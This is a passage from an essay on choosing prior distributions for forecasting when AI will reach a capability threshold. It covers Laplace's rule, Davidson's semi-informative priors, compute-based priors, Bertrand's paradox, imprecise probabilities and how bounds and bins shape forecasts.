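Replacing the flat prior with Jaynes's own ignorance prior for a chance of success, 1/[p(1 − p)], makes things worse. After n failures and no successes, the density is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹/p. This curve rises so steeply as p approaches zero that the area under it is infinite, so no rescaling can turn it into a probability distribution. The prior therefore gives no forecast until someone observes a success.

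A forecaster could exclude values of p below some floor, but the floor would then determine the forecast. If the yearly chance can't be lower than one in a thousand, 70 failures leave a 5.8% chance of success in the next ten years. With a floor of one in a million, the chance is 1.5%, and it approaches zero as the floor does.

Jaynes might have replied that this result is correct. The prior was meant for someone who doesn't know whether success is possible, and repeated failure should make such a person suspect that it isn't. Jaynes interpreted Laplace's flat prior as including one observed success. An AI forecaster has seen many failures but no success, so the 12.3% depends on an observation that nobody has made.

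### Semi-informative priors

Davidson kept the model of repeated trials but chose the starting point from history. The main input is the first-trial probability, 1/N, which is how likely success seemed in the first year of serious effort. In the simplest version, the chance of success in the next m years after n failures is

m/(N + n + m − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson preferred values between 100 and 1,000, with a central estimate of 300. He based these partly on a list of 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years, and partly on a set of notable mathematical conjectures, where an unsolved one had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in the next year. He considered all such comparisons fairly weak. He called the result a "semi-informative prior" because it uses a little information about research projects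 in general but none about how AI works.

| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2020 | Chance by 2036, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 19.8% | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The last column adds six more failures to Davidson's calculation. Most of the drop comes from having ten years left instead of sixteen, because with a first-trial probability of 1/300, six failures barely change the estimated chance for any single year.

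Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years researchers had spent on AI. He estimated that AI research was growing at 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research as a whole, so each year would contain more trials, and the central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he instead defined a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone had used to develop an AI system, the estimate was 15%, partly because he put half the weight on a version that starts counting trials only once computing power comparable to the brain's becomes affordable.

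He then gave the three definitions equal weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and adjusted the weights for how well each version had predicted the failures so far. The result was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%. The method therefore still relies on judgement rather than a rule for ignorance, but it puts that judgement into a few numbers that other people can inspect and change.

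### Whether the trials are alike

All of this assumes that each trial has the same chance of success. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published an explanation of the report, *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), which calls the assumption "somewhat dubious".

One objection is that early attempts to build AGI had almost no chance of success. If nobody could have built it on the computers of 1960, the failure to do so then is not evidence about the chance now. Dropping the early failures greatly changes the forecast from Laplace's rule. A count from 2000 gives 26 failures and a 27% chance of success within ten years, while a count from 2012 gives 14 failures and a 40% chance. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the start date hardly matters. Davidson's estimate for 2036 was 4.2% when he counted from 1956 and 4.8% from 2000.

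Davidson also replied by modelling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. The yearly chance of success is then very low in the first decades, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years, it is within a factor of two of the yearly chance in the simple model. Someone who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. Davidson tested only a few models of this kind, and he didn't regard the argument as conclusive.

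The other objection is that recent years contain far more effort than earlier ones, so 2023 and 2026 seem unlikely to have offered the same chance of crossing a threshold. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Epoch AI, 2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an independent monitoring group estimated that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before.

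Counting trials by researchers or compute was meant to solve this, but compute has grown faster than one of the input forecasts assumed. In the more conservative of Davidson's two scenarios for compute, the largest training run in 2036 would cost $100 million at a hundredth of the 2020 price per operation, which comes to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which the company xAI released in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so developers had nearly reached the 2036 figure eleven years early.

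In Davidson's framework, each of those increases in compute counts as another failure. A model that can barely write a paragraph and one that falls just short of the threshold lower the forecast by the same amount, because the framework records only whether AGI has arrived. Davidson acknowledged this in 2021 and thought it made the forecasts for the next few years too high, since the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. After six years of rapid improvement, ignoring how close the systems have come may well make the forecasts too low. The 8% is best read as an estimate that a person could reasonably have made in 2020 from very little information.

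### A flat prior on orders of magnitude of compute

Another approach drops the trials and assumes that AI will cross the threshold once somebody trains a model with enough compute, where the amount needed is fixed but unknown to the forecaster. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and Grok 4 took roughly 1,700 times as much.

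Training compute varies so widely that a forecaster would naturally give each order of magnitude equal probability, which is the log-uniform prior applied to compute instead of the wait. Jaynes's argument from transformation groups supports this prior better here because the range for compute can be a million to one, compared with 30 to one for the wait.

Say the forecaster thinks the threshold requires between 5 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10³² FLOP. This is a range of six orders of magnitude, starting from Grok 4, and each order gets a probability of one sixth. To turn this into a distribution over dates, the forecaster needs a projection of compute. If the largest training run grows by g orders of magnitude in a given year, then

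chance of arrival in that year = g/6.

The distribution over dates is flat only while g stays constant, that is, while compute grows exponentially. If compute grew by the same number of FLOP every year, each year would cover a smaller fraction of an order of magnitude than the last, and the yearly chance would fall.

If compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude a year for five years, the chance of arrival is 6.7% a year over that period. If growth then slows to 0.1 orders of magnitude a year as money or electricity runs short, the chance falls to 1.7% a year.

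| | Growth stays at 0.4 | Growth falls to 0.1 after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within 5 years | 33% | 33% |
| Chance within 10 years | 67% | 42% |
| Median wait | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| Time to cover the whole range | 15 years | 45 years |

With the slowdown, the forecast's median is 15 years, close to the flat prior's 15.5. But the forecast puts a 33% chance on the first five years, compared with the flat prior's 14%, and a 25% chance on a wait longer than 30 years, which the flat prior rules out. An upper bound on compute doesn't imply an upper bound of 30 years on the date.

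A flat prior on the date can therefore be right for a forecaster who is indifferent about compute and expects steady exponential growth. The growth trend would justify the prior, rather than ignorance about the date, so the forecaster would have to give up the flat shape if the trend changed.

### How fast compute is growing

The rate of 0.4 is close to one recent measurement. In Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You (2026) found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. They also found some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between generations of chips.

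Training compute can grow faster or slower than chip sales, because a company can devote a larger share of its chips to one model or use most of them to serve customers. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The capacity to run AI agents, by contrast, depends on more than how much arithmetic chips can do. Jason Li (2026) estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year.

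| Measure | Growth per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to cover six orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 0.40 | 15 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6× | 0.66 | 9 |
| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5× | 0.70 | 9 |
| Power of chips sold per quarter, in 2023 | 6× | 0.78 | 8 |

So the same flat prior on six orders of magnitude covers anywhere from 8 to 15 years, depending on which of these growth rates the forecaster extrapolates. Training compute is the closest match to the quantity in the example. But its fivefold yearly increase can't continue for long if the supply of chips grows only 2.5-fold a year, because a single training run would need an ever larger share of the world's chips.

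The range matters as much as the growth rate. Davidson's own compute calculations use Ajeya Cotra's estimate that evolution performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP in the nervous systems of animals. A forecaster who took this as the upper limit would spread the probability over a little more than 14 orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, the yearly chance would fall from 6.7% to 2.8%.

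### Whether compute is the right scale

The example assumes that a threshold corresponds to a fixed amount of training compute, and recent evidence counts against this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, attributes most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, under a fifth of what Grok 4 used a year earlier.

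A prior that starts at the largest training run so far therefore gives no probability to a smaller but better-designed model crossing the threshold, which is quite likely. It is somewhat uncertain how general the pattern is. In a LessWrong discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), one participant noted that "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's strongest models used more.

Training methods can also raise a model's abilities without much change in what it learned during pretraining, when developers train it to predict text. The model's remaining error on that task is called the pretraining loss. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's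 index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than OpenAI's o3 but scored much lower, 137 against 149. So replacing compute with pretraining loss would not give a reliable scale either.

A forecaster can try to repair the scale by using effective compute, which multiplies the physical compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, this counts as a doubling. The forecaster then needs to know how fast algorithms improve, and estimates differ widely:

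- Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, places models and tests on a single scale to compare them over long periods, and estimates a gain of about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly later models match the ability of earlier ones with less compute, and gets 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

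A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post argued that the highest figures depend on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. According to the commenter, their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily match them with less. This seems a good reason not to use the highest figures for progress at the frontier, but the gap between threefold and sixfold is already large enough to change the forecast.

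Suppose the six orders of magnitude refer to the compute that the threshold would require with today's algorithms, and physical compute grows by 0.4 orders a year.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute, orders of magnitude per year | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 33% |
| 3× | 0.88 | 73% |
| 6× | 1.18 | 98% |
| 16× | 1.60 | 100% |

Few people who claimed ignorance at first would accept a 98% chance within five years. They would probably decide that the range should have been wider, because thresholds that need 10³⁵ FLOP with today's algorithms no longer look out of reach. Widening the range from six orders of magnitude to twelve lowers the chance to 49%. But the principle of indifference does not specify twelve, and anyone who widens the range until the forecast looks reasonable is relying on an opinion about the date.

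Adding the two growth rates also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace if compute growth slowed. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Kaplan still considers it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by the time horizon, the length of task that AI agents can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. Both the time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019. In their model, investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. If compute growth slows to a quarter of its rate, so does growth in the time horizon.

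Some algorithms also work better at larger scales, which makes it hard to say how much of an improvement comes from the algorithm and how much from the compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A single yearly figure for algorithmic progress can't describe both gains.

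The forecast after a slowdown in compute growth depends heavily on whether algorithmic progress slows too. With the flat prior over twelve orders of magnitude of effective compute, compute growth of 0.4 orders a year and a sixfold yearly gain from algorithms give a 9.8% chance of arrival in each of the first five years. If compute growth then falls to 0.1 orders a year and algorithmic progress is unaffected, the yearly chance falls to 7.3%. If algorithmic progress slows in proportion, it falls to 2.5%. The two forecasts use the same prior but make different assumptions about how AI research works.

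## The view that ignorance fixes no single distribution

A forecaster who moves the prior from the date to the process behind it must still choose a range for compute and a rate of algorithmic progress. A sceptic can conclude that forecasters will always have to make some choice like this, because ignorance alone does not determine a probability distribution. The classic argument for this uses Bertrand's problem about a random chord.

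### Bertrand's three answers

Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, shows how the chance that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed triangle depends on what a person spreads probability over:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and spread probability evenly over the angles it can take. The long chords pass through the triangle and take up 60 of the 180 degrees, so the answer is 1/3.
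- Fix the chord's direction and spread probability evenly over its distance from the centre. The long chords lie within half a radius of the centre, so the answer is 1/2.
- Spread probability evenly over the possible positions of the chord's midpoint. The long chords have midpoints in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the answer is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that none of the answers was right or wrong and that "the question is badly posed". Specifying how to draw the chord gives a single answer, but Shackel and Rowbottom consider this an evasion, because the question was what to believe without knowing the method.

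### Why entropy does not choose among them

Maximum entropy seems to offer a way out, since it could in principle rank every possible distribution over chords and pick the least committal. Shackel and Rowbottom argue that it can't. (Jaynes published a solution to the chord problem in 1973, but it relies on symmetry and calculates no entropies.)

Their argument starts from the fact that a collection of chords has no measure of its own. A line has length and a surface has area, but a collection of chords has neither, because each chord is itself a set of points. To assign probabilities, someone has to match the chords with something measurable, such as angles or midpoints. The probability of a long chord can be any number between 0 and 1, depending on how the chords are matched.

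The entropy of a continuous distribution can also be infinite. Infinitely many distributions over chords have unbounded entropy, so none of them is the unique maximum. This would not matter if they all gave long chords the same probability. That probability would have to be one half, because any such distribution that favours long chords has a counterpart that swaps the probabilities of long and short chords.

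But the same reasoning would also assign a probability of one half to chords shorter than half the triangle's side, and one half to chords between half the side and the full side. Together these make up all the chords shorter than the side, which would then have a probability of one instead of one half.

A defender of maximum entropy could exclude distributions with unbounded entropy, but Shackel and Rowbottom see no principled reason to do so, since the principle was meant to favour high entropy. The remaining candidates for the maximum would still include the uniform distributions over angles and over distances from the centre. These give probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, so Bertrand's original paradox would remain.

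### Whether time's natural length helps

A waiting time differs from a chord because the stretch from year 5 to year 10 has a length that clocks can measure. Shackel and Rowbottom themselves contrast chords with a line segment, whose natural measure is the distance between its ends. Unbounded entropy isn't a problem, because entropy measured in years has a maximum on a finite interval. This is the best reply on behalf of flat priors over dates, and it gives some reason to prefer years to speed, since no instrument measures the speed of progress towards a capability threshold.

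However, the length of a period and the probability that something happens in it are different quantities. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) discusses Bas van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 metres. Spreading probability evenly over side lengths gives a 1/2 chance that the next cube's side is at most 1 metre. Spreading it evenly over the area of a face, which can be up to 4 square metres, gives 1/4 for the same event. Length and area are natural measures for sides and faces respectively, but neither gives information about how the factory chooses its sizes.

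Colours of light raise the same difficulty. Physicists can measure both the wavelength and the frequency of light precisely. Visible wavelengths run from about 400 to 700 nanometres, so a flat prior on wavelength gives the range from 400 to 500 a probability of about 33%. A flat prior on frequency gives the same colours about 47%.

Even when time has a natural measure, a flat prior on a duration is correct only if the process makes equal intervals equally likely. If a bus comes every 30 minutes and a passenger arrives at a random moment, a flat prior on the wait is correct, because the wait is equally likely to end in any of the 30 minutes. The time until a radioactive atom decays can be measured in the same minutes, but a flat prior would be wrong there, because the atom is more likely to decay in an earlier minute than in a later one.

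Bradley distinguishes explicit invariances, which follow from what a person knows, from default invariances, which the person merely has no reason to reject. For the threshold, a wait of less than five years and the corresponding speed are the same event by arithmetic, so giving them the same probability is an explicit invariance. Giving equal probability to equal numbers of years is only a default invariance, since being able to measure time in years isn't knowledge about AI.

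### Accepting more than one answer

Williamson's objective Bayesianism, which relies on maximum entropy, tolerates some non-uniqueness. According to Bradley, it lets evidence determine the basic variable, so if someone describes the factory as making cubes of random side length, a flat prior on side length is appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* reports Williamson's reason: the choice of language encodes some of a person's evidence.

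A forecaster asked "How many years?" could use this argument to justify a flat prior on years. The argument is plausible when experts have settled on a variable after long experience with it, but weaker for AI dates, because people count in years for nearly everything. Shackel and Rowbottom are less tolerant of non-uniqueness, which they call "a polite term for inconsistency" unless a substantial philosophical theory explains it.

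Subjective Bayesians such as Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti don't expect evidence to determine a unique prior. They treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief and require them to be coherent, meaning they must not commit the person to bets that together guarantee a loss. A ticket that pays one unit if the threshold arrives within five years is worth 0.47 units on the log-uniform prior and 0.14 on the flat one. A forecaster who switched between the two could buy the ticket for 0.47 and sell it for 0.14, losing 0.33 whatever happened, while one who kept to either prior would avoid this loss.

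On this view a flat prior is permissible, but it rests on the forecaster's judgement that year 3 and year 27 are equally likely. The maximum-entropy theorem doesn't make that judgement any more authoritative, and a colleague who disagrees has made no mistake. The drawback is that coherence permits almost any prior, including one that gives a 99% chance of arrival in year 17. Bradley describes a coherent prior on which seeing a coin land heads makes a person almost certain that the next toss will be tails.

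The philosopher Roger White has argued against such permissiveness and defended the principle of indifference. *Impermissive Bayesianism* finds his arguments unsuccessful.

### Ignorance without a single distribution

Other critics object to representing ignorance by any single distribution. Benétreau-Dupin (2014), in *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much*, considers the claim that Shakespeare's *The Tempest* has exactly 16,633 words. A person with no idea of the length who spreads belief evenly over 20,000 possible lengths gives the claim a probability of 1 in 20,000. The same person might give a similarly low probability to the claim that Shakespeare wrote the screenplay of a 1956 film. There is good evidence against the second claim and none against the first, but the probabilities don't show this difference. Similarly, the flat prior's 86% chance that the threshold takes more than five years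 looks like an informed opinion.

Norton's *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008) argues that the usual principles of indifference are sound and that the contradictions come from insisting on representing ignorance with a probability distribution. Greater ignorance brings more symmetries, and eventually no distribution can respect them all.

His argument works for the threshold too. Suppose the forecaster is so ignorant that it makes no difference if we reverse the interval, replacing a wait of t years with one of 31 − t, or swap wait for speed, which in suitable units replaces t with 30/t. The first symmetry makes a wait under 2 years as probable as one over 29 years. The second makes it as probable as one over 15 years. The probability of a wait between 15 and 29 years must therefore be zero. Repeating the argument with other cut-offs removes all the probability from the interval.

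A defender of the flat prior can deny that waits and speeds are interchangeable, but only by knowing something that distinguishes them. Norton instead represents complete ignorance by a single value that applies to every claim that could be true or false. "Within five years", "within ten years" and "not within five years" all get this value. The values don't add up as probabilities do, and Norton accepts that Bayesian updating can't change them. A forecaster can use this approach to describe total ignorance but not to make a forecast.

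### Using a set of priors

Defenders of imprecise probability use a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Benétreau-Dupin, following the philosopher James Joyce, compares this set to a committee. Each member has one prior and updates it by Bayes's rule, and the committee's opinions are those that all its members share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Jake Chandler's argument for this approach, which is based on two requirements for suspending judgement. Someone who suspends judgement about a quantity should treat intervals of equal size alike, and should also suspend judgement about the quantity's reciprocal. For example, someone who suspends judgement about how long ice stays in a cloud should also suspend judgement about how fast it falls. No single distribution meets both requirements, but the set of all distributions does.

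For the threshold, a small set of priors could consist of the three that are flat in years, log years and speed. Their probabilities of arrival within five years are 14%, 47% and 83%, so the set gives no single probability for that outcome. On all three priors, though, the threshold will probably arrive within 20 years, with a probability of at least 66%.

The organisation that can spend 1 unit to avoid a loss of 5 now has to decide without a single probability. If it doesn't prepare, its expected loss is between 0.69 and 4.14 units, depending on the prior. It should prepare under a rule based only on the worst of these expectations, but not under one based only on the best. Benétreau-Dupin lists both rules among several options, some of which would permit either choice. The organisation no longer has to choose a prior, but it has to choose a decision rule, which matters just as much.

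The three priors were also chosen arbitrarily. A forecaster who wants to assume nothing beyond the bounds would include every distribution between 1 and 30 years, and the chance of arrival within five years would then range from 0% to 100%. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) explains the appeal of such a set, which treats all the possibilities alike and makes an event's probability independent of how finely someone divides the alternatives. The paper cites a proof by the statistician Peter Walley that only this maximally imprecise model satisfies both conditions. The objection about splitting cases therefore applies to the flat prior but not to this model.

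The drawback is that evidence can't narrow the range. If five years pass without the threshold being reached, the set still contains one distribution that puts all its probability between years 5 and 10 and another that puts all of it after year 10, so the chance of arrival in the next five years is still anywhere from 0% to 100%. Better evidence doesn't help. A report that is four times as likely if arrival is near raises a probability of 20% to 50% and one of 50% to 80%, but it leaves 0% and 100% unchanged, and the values in between still fill the whole range. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, I. First results* (2022) notes that no data set can overcome this problem.

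Bradley thinks this is the correct result for complete ignorance, but adds that people are almost never completely ignorant. As one remedy, Walley proposed mixing a fixed prior with a limited share of any other distribution. The table shows the results for a 10% share.

| Set of distributions | Chance of arrival within 5 years | Chance in the next 5 years, after 5 without arrival |
|---|---|---|
| The three priors | 14–83% | 20–60% |
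| Every distribution within the bounds | 0–100% | 0–100% |
| 90% flat, 10% anything | 12–22% | 18–29% |
| 90% log-uniform, 10% anything | 43–53% | 32–49% |

The mixtures respond to evidence, but their initial ranges don't overlap, so the forecaster still has to choose between years and log years. Other remedies use "near-ignorance" sets, which are as wide as possible on some questions but not on others. Piatti and colleagues show that these can also prevent learning if there is any chance of misreading an observation. That would matter for AI, where people may disagree about whether a system has crossed a threshold.

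### White's coin

White objects to imprecise probabilities with a thought experiment. Suppose someone knows whether the threshold will be reached within five years. They write the true answer, "within" or "later", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, so that the writing hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with "within" showing.

Before the toss, all three priors in the committee gave heads a probability of 50%. The toss came up "within", so the coin landed heads if and only if "within" is the true answer, and each prior's probability of heads now equals its probability of arrival within five years. The committee's range for heads has widened from 50% to 14–83%. If "later" had come up, the range would have been 17–86%. For the set of all distributions, the range would be 0–100% in either case.

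It seems absurd that looking at a fair coin should make a precise opinion about it imprecise, whichever side it shows. This change also appears to violate van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires people to adopt now any opinion they know they will hold after learning more. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that defenders of imprecision must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or admit that the rational probabilities in White's case are precise.

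The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one reply, which considers each member of the committee separately. The member who gives early arrival 14% will give heads 14% if "within" comes up and 86% if "later" does. These average to 50%, so this member satisfies the Reflection Principle, and so do the others. The word on the coin is relevant evidence for anyone who doesn't give early arrival exactly 50%. The two outcomes also leave the committee with different sets of distributions, even when the range for heads is the same.

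This answers the charge of inconsistency reasonably well, but it leaves a practical problem. I. J. Good proved that, for someone with a single prior, free information never makes decisions worse on average. Suppose a ticket costs 0.40 units and pays one unit if the coin landed heads. Before looking at the coin, the whole committee values the ticket at 0.50 and buys it. After looking, a committee that judges by its most pessimistic member values it at 0.14 or 0.17 and refuses, so it would have done better not to look.

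## How the choice of bounds and bins shapes the forecast

The three priors on the committee spread probability differently between 1 and 30 years, but they all use those two bounds. The forecaster in the example knows the bounds. Real forecasters have to choose them, and a different choice can change the forecast as much as a different prior can.

### How much the bounds decide

| Bounds, in years | Flat: chance within 5 years | Flat: median wait | Log-uniform: chance within 5 years | Log-uniform: median wait |
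|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 30 | 13.8% | 15.5 years | 47% | 5.5 years |
| 1 to 50 | 8.2% | 25.5 years | 41% | 7.1 years |
| 1 to 100 | 4.0% | 50.5 years | 35% | 10 years |
| 0.1 to 30 | 16.4% | 15.1 years | 69% | 1.7 years |

The flat prior depends mostly on the upper bound. Its density is one divided by the length of the interval, so raising the upper bound from 30 years to 100 cuts the probability of arrival within five years by 71%. Under a log-uniform prior, the same change cuts that probability by only 26%, because it adds fewer than two doublings to the nearly five already in the interval.

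The lower bound, by contrast, mainly affects the log-uniform prior. Reducing it from a year to 0.1 years, or about five weeks, barely changes the flat prior, but the log-uniform prior puts 40% of its probability on the time between five weeks and one year. A lower bound of four days raises the log-uniform chance within five years to 77%, and that chance approaches 100% as the bound approaches zero. A forecaster who picks the log-uniform prior because they know nothing about the time scale therefore still needs a firm opinion about the shortest possible wait.

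The organisation that can spend 1 unit to avoid losing 5 should prepare if the chance of arrival within five years exceeds 20%. With a flat prior starting at year 1, the chance exceeds 20% only if the upper bound is below 21 years, whereas a log-uniform prior with the same starting year puts it above 20% for any upper bound below 3,125 years.

### Later and never

Some quantities in AI forecasting have a real upper bound, such as test scores and the share of jobs that AI can do, neither of which can exceed 100%. The date when AI reaches a given threshold has no such limit, since a technical approach can stall for decades and governments can ban the research. An upper bound of 30 years may come from a planning horizon or the length of a career, and nothing guarantees that AI will reach the threshold by then.

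AI researchers don't accept a 30-year limit for the most ambitious thresholds. In its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 90%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports median answers of 50 years for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 100 years for the automation of every occupation. At least half of these respondents therefore saw a 10% or greater chance that the wait would exceed 30 years.

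The simplest fix is to reserve some probability for "later or never" and spread the rest over the interval. Reserving 25% lowers the flat prior's chance within five years from 13.8% to 10.3% and raises the median wait from 15.5 years to 20.3. If the reserved share is more than half, the median lies beyond the interval or doesn't exist.

Maximum entropy can't set the probability reserved for "later or never", because the result depends on how the forecaster lists the cases. "Later or never" gets 3.3% if it is listed alongside 29 yearly bins, but 50% if the only alternative is "within 30 years". The forecaster has to judge how likely a long delay or outright failure is.

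Researchers can ask for this judgement separately, as the Forecasting Research Institute did in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked a panel for the chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the year they would expect this if it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance, and the median year was 2050. Combining these answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and an overall median in the late 2050s, though medians from two questions don't combine exactly. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date would leave out the 20% chance that the agreement comes after 2100 or never.

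### An uncertain upper bound

A forecaster can also keep the flat prior and admit to being unsure where it ends. Suppose they would spread belief evenly from zero to s if they knew that the longest possible wait was s years, and their uncertainty about s has density g(s). A wait of t years is possible only if the bound is at least t, so the overall density is

f(t) = ∫ g(s)/s ds, with the integral running from t to infinity.

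As t increases, fewer bounds contribute to the integral, so f can stay level or fall but never rise.

The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin showed in 1938 that the converse also holds. Mixtures of flat priors starting at zero are exactly the distributions whose density never increases. The proof in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (2022) constructs the mixture explicitly. If F(s) is the chance that the wait is at most s, the chance that the bound is at most s must be F(s) − s f(s). For a smooth density this means

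g(s) = −s f′(s),

which can't be negative when f never rises. The weights also add up to one, so the result is, as *The Zaporozhets-Tarasov Inequality for an Arbitrary Planar Convex Body* (2026) puts it, "a genuine probability mixture, not merely a formal linear combination".

The theorem shows that saying "flat up to some limit" commits a forecaster to little. A forecaster who thinks the threshold arrives at a constant rate of 5% a year, with no upper bound, has the same distribution over dates as one who holds a flat prior up to an unknown bound that averages 40 years. Gott's rule and Laplace's rule also give densities that never rise, so they are mixtures of flat priors too. The phrase excludes only distributions in which some later date is likelier than an earlier one, such as the log-normal, which rises to a peak before it falls.

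To take a worked case, let the bound be log-uniform between 10 and 100 years, so that g(s) = 1/(s ln 10). The density of the wait is then

- (1/10 − 1/100)/ln 10, or 3.9% per year, for waits of up to 10 years
- (1/t − 1/100)/ln 10 for waits of 10 to 100 years.

The density is constant at 3.9% per year for the first ten years because every possible bound is at least ten years. It then falls to 1.7% per year at year 20, 0.4% at year 50, and zero at year 100. The chance of arrival within five years is 5 × 3.9%, or 19.5%. The median wait is 13.3 years, and there is a 22% chance of waiting more than 30 years.

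Treating the bound as uncertain gives a higher chance within five years than picking a typical bound. The median bound is 32 years, and a flat prior from zero to 32 gives a 15.6% chance within five years. Averaging over the possible bounds gives more because short bounds concentrate the probability in fewer years. A bound of 10 years implies a 50% chance within five years and a bound of 100 implies 5%, so even a modest chance of a short bound raises the average considerably. With the bound uncertain, the organisation's expected loss from being unprepared is 0.98 units, almost exactly the cost of preparing.

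The forecaster still has to choose a scale for the bound. If the prior on the bound is flat between 10 and 100 years instead of log-uniform, the chance within five years is 12.8%. This differs from the log-uniform answer by a factor of 1.5, while flat and log-uniform priors on the wait itself, between 1 and 30 years, give answers that differ by a factor of 3.4. The choice of scale is still arbitrary, but it matters less here when it applies to the bound rather than the wait.

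Uncertainty about the lower bound makes the density rise over time. Suppose the upper bound is 30 years, and the earliest possible arrival is equally likely to be year 1 or year 5. Arrival before year 5 is possible only in the first case, so the density is 1.7% per year until then and 3.7% afterwards. A forecaster who is unsure of both bounds gets a density that rises, levels off and then falls. This shape is closer to the curves most forecasters draw than a flat line is, even though the forecaster's density would be flat if they knew the bounds.

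### How bins affect people's judgements

People's judgments of what is likely also depend on how the possibilities are divided. Analysts often get probabilities from an expert by splitting the range into bins and asking about each one. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that the answers are biased towards an even split over the bins the analyst chose. They suspect that people start by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

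The wording of a question can suggest bins without listing any. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, uses the example of whether Sunday will be the hottest day of the week. A person may start from a probability of 1/2 if they think of the alternatives as "hotter" and "not hotter", or 1/7 if they compare Sunday with each of the other six days.

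*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models the bias as a weighted average. With n bins and a weight w on the even split, the stated probability of a bin is

w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × the support that the person's knowledge gives it.

Suppose a person's knowledge supports a 13.8% chance of arrival within five years, and the even split gets a weight of 30%, chosen only for illustration.

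| Bins on the form | Stated chance within 5 years |
|---|---|
| 29 one-year bins | 13.8% |
| Six bins, ending at years 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 | 14.7% |
| Within five years, or later | 24.7% |
| Four one-year bins up to year 5, then "later" | 33.7% |

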